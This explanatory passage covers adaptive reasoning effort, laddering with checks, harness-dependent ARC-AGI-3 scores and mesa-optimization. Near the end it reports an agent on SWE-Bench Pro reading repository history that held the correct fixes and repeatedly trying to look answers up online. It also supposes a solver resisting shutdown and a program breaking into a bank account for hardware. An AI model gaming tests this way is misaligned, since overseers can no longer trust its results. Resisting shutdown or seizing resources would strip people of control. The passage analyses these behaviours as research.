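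A more flexible rule continues reasoning only while the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the penalty for using more tokens, much as the game-playing programs weigh the value of each computation. In the invented workload, nine more units of reasoning on a hard question raise the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 80%, a gain of 0.40 against a penalty of 0.09. On an easy question, the same nine units add only 0.02, which is less than the penalty, so the model should stop. A rule that considers only the next unit can stop too early, like the myopic rule in chess.

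More work can also replace a good answer with a bad one. When Snell and colleagues let a model revise its answers, about 38% of the correct ones became incorrect. So they chose from all the answers in the series instead of always using the last one. A stopping rule therefore works better if the program keeps its earlier answers, as the mail sorter does.

If a reliable check is available, the program can reason briefly, test its answer, and reason at length only if the answer fails. Sun and colleagues call this "naïve laddering". In the invented workload, suppose the long program can solve everything the short one can and the check uses no resources. Laddering then answers 93.6% of questions correctly and uses 2.6 units on average, for a score of 0.910. This is better than perfect sorting by difficulty, because the check also identifies the hard questions that the short program gets right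 and the easy ones it gets wrong. Laddering still scores higher than the sorter that uses half a unit as long as each check uses less than about 2.3 units.

In the experiments, laddering matched or beat the highest effort level for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered its cost by 17.4%. Kimi K3 improved from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30.5% lower cost. Four of the eight models became more expensive on that benchmark, because both attempts add to the cost when the first one fails.

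Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. Fixed effort allowed one attempt at each agent task, while laddering allowed two and used the benchmark's own test to check whether the first had succeeded. Comparing laddering with two attempts at high effort would help separate the benefit of a retry from the benefit of starting at low effort. Many real tasks have no such test, or have one that takes a person longer to carry out than the model takes to do the task.

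The savings also depend on the value of the user's waiting time, which Sun and colleagues set at \$33.54 an hour, the average American wage. Laddering with GPT-5.6 Terra was 4.8% cheaper than extra-high effort on the bill alone, and 19.5% cheaper with waiting time included. Including it at that rate suits a user who sits and waits, but an hour of delay may hardly matter to someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

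### Scores for whole programs

An evaluation of a language model usually scores the weights together with the surrounding code, often called a harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
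|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | \$49,791 | \$23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | \$38,166 | \$21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,090 | \$19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$40,705 | \$18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | \$37,317 | \$18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,098 | \$17,332 |

The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features designed by OpenAI. The adapter with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than the standard harness at maximum effort. On the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster.

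Higher effort often lowered the total cost here, unlike in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, probably because a player who understands a game sooner needs fewer moves, and each move requires another call to the model. The price of one call therefore doesn't reliably predict the cost of finishing the game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. It scored 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens, when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI sells the service it recommends for avoiding these problems,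 but ARC Prize's later tests support its claim that the problems matter.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A widely repeated but misleading comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had published the comparison itself, points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

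### Being selected for a score and pursuing it

Training optimises a program's score, but the resulting program need not optimise anything itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of a neural network that classifies images. The training algorithm searches for weights that produce few errors, and the finished network then generally turns an image into a label without searching for anything.

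A trained network could also run its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimizer" and the algorithm that trained it the "base optimizer". The network's search needs an objective, which may differ from the score used in training. This objective and the training score can lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere.

A model that adjusts its reasoning length need not be pursuing its reward either. Suppose the hard questions in the invented workload all happen to be long. Training might then produce a program that reasons at length whenever a question is long. This program scores 0.892, as high as a perfect sorter, without estimating the benefit of reasoning. If the hard questions later become short and the easy ones long, it reasons at length about the easy ones and scores 0.774, less than either fixed program. A program that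 weighed the likely benefit of reasoning against the computation it takes could adjust to the change.

*Two senses of “optimizer”*, an essay by one of Hubinger's co-authors, uses the word both for a system that runs an algorithm to solve an optimisation problem and for one that steers its surroundings in a particular direction. A program that solves systems of linear constraints is an optimiser only in the first sense, while a simple learning agent that looks up each action in a table may be one only in the second. The essay argues that some warnings about AI move from the first meaning to the second without explaining why a better problem-solver would start to steer the world.

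The essay contrasts a fast solver of linear constraints with a solver that also tries to prevent people from switching it off. The two differ in kind, even if the first is better at the mathematics. One critic objects in the comments that every computation is a physical process that affects its surroundings, so the first kind of optimiser is always also the second. Another commenter replies that having side effects is not the same as systematically pushing the world towards some state.

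A more specific objection is that a system searching for the program that would answer soonest might choose one that breaks into a bank account to buy faster hardware. The commenter who raised this suggests scoring programs by a fixed formula for their speed instead of by the time they actually take. A penalty on tokens similarly removes the incentive to get faster hardware, because faster hardware does not reduce the number of tokens. An agent with tools could still affect the world for other reasons.

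It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is pursuing its score. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the history of each software project could contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. It still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

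This behaviour could come from an agent searching for any way to pass the tests, or from one that had learned to consult existing solutions because doing so usually helps programmers. An experimenter could distinguish them by letting the agent discover that look-ups never work and then offering it another shortcut to passing the tests. An agent pursuing the test score should take the new shortcut, while one that had only learned to look for existing solutions might ignore it.
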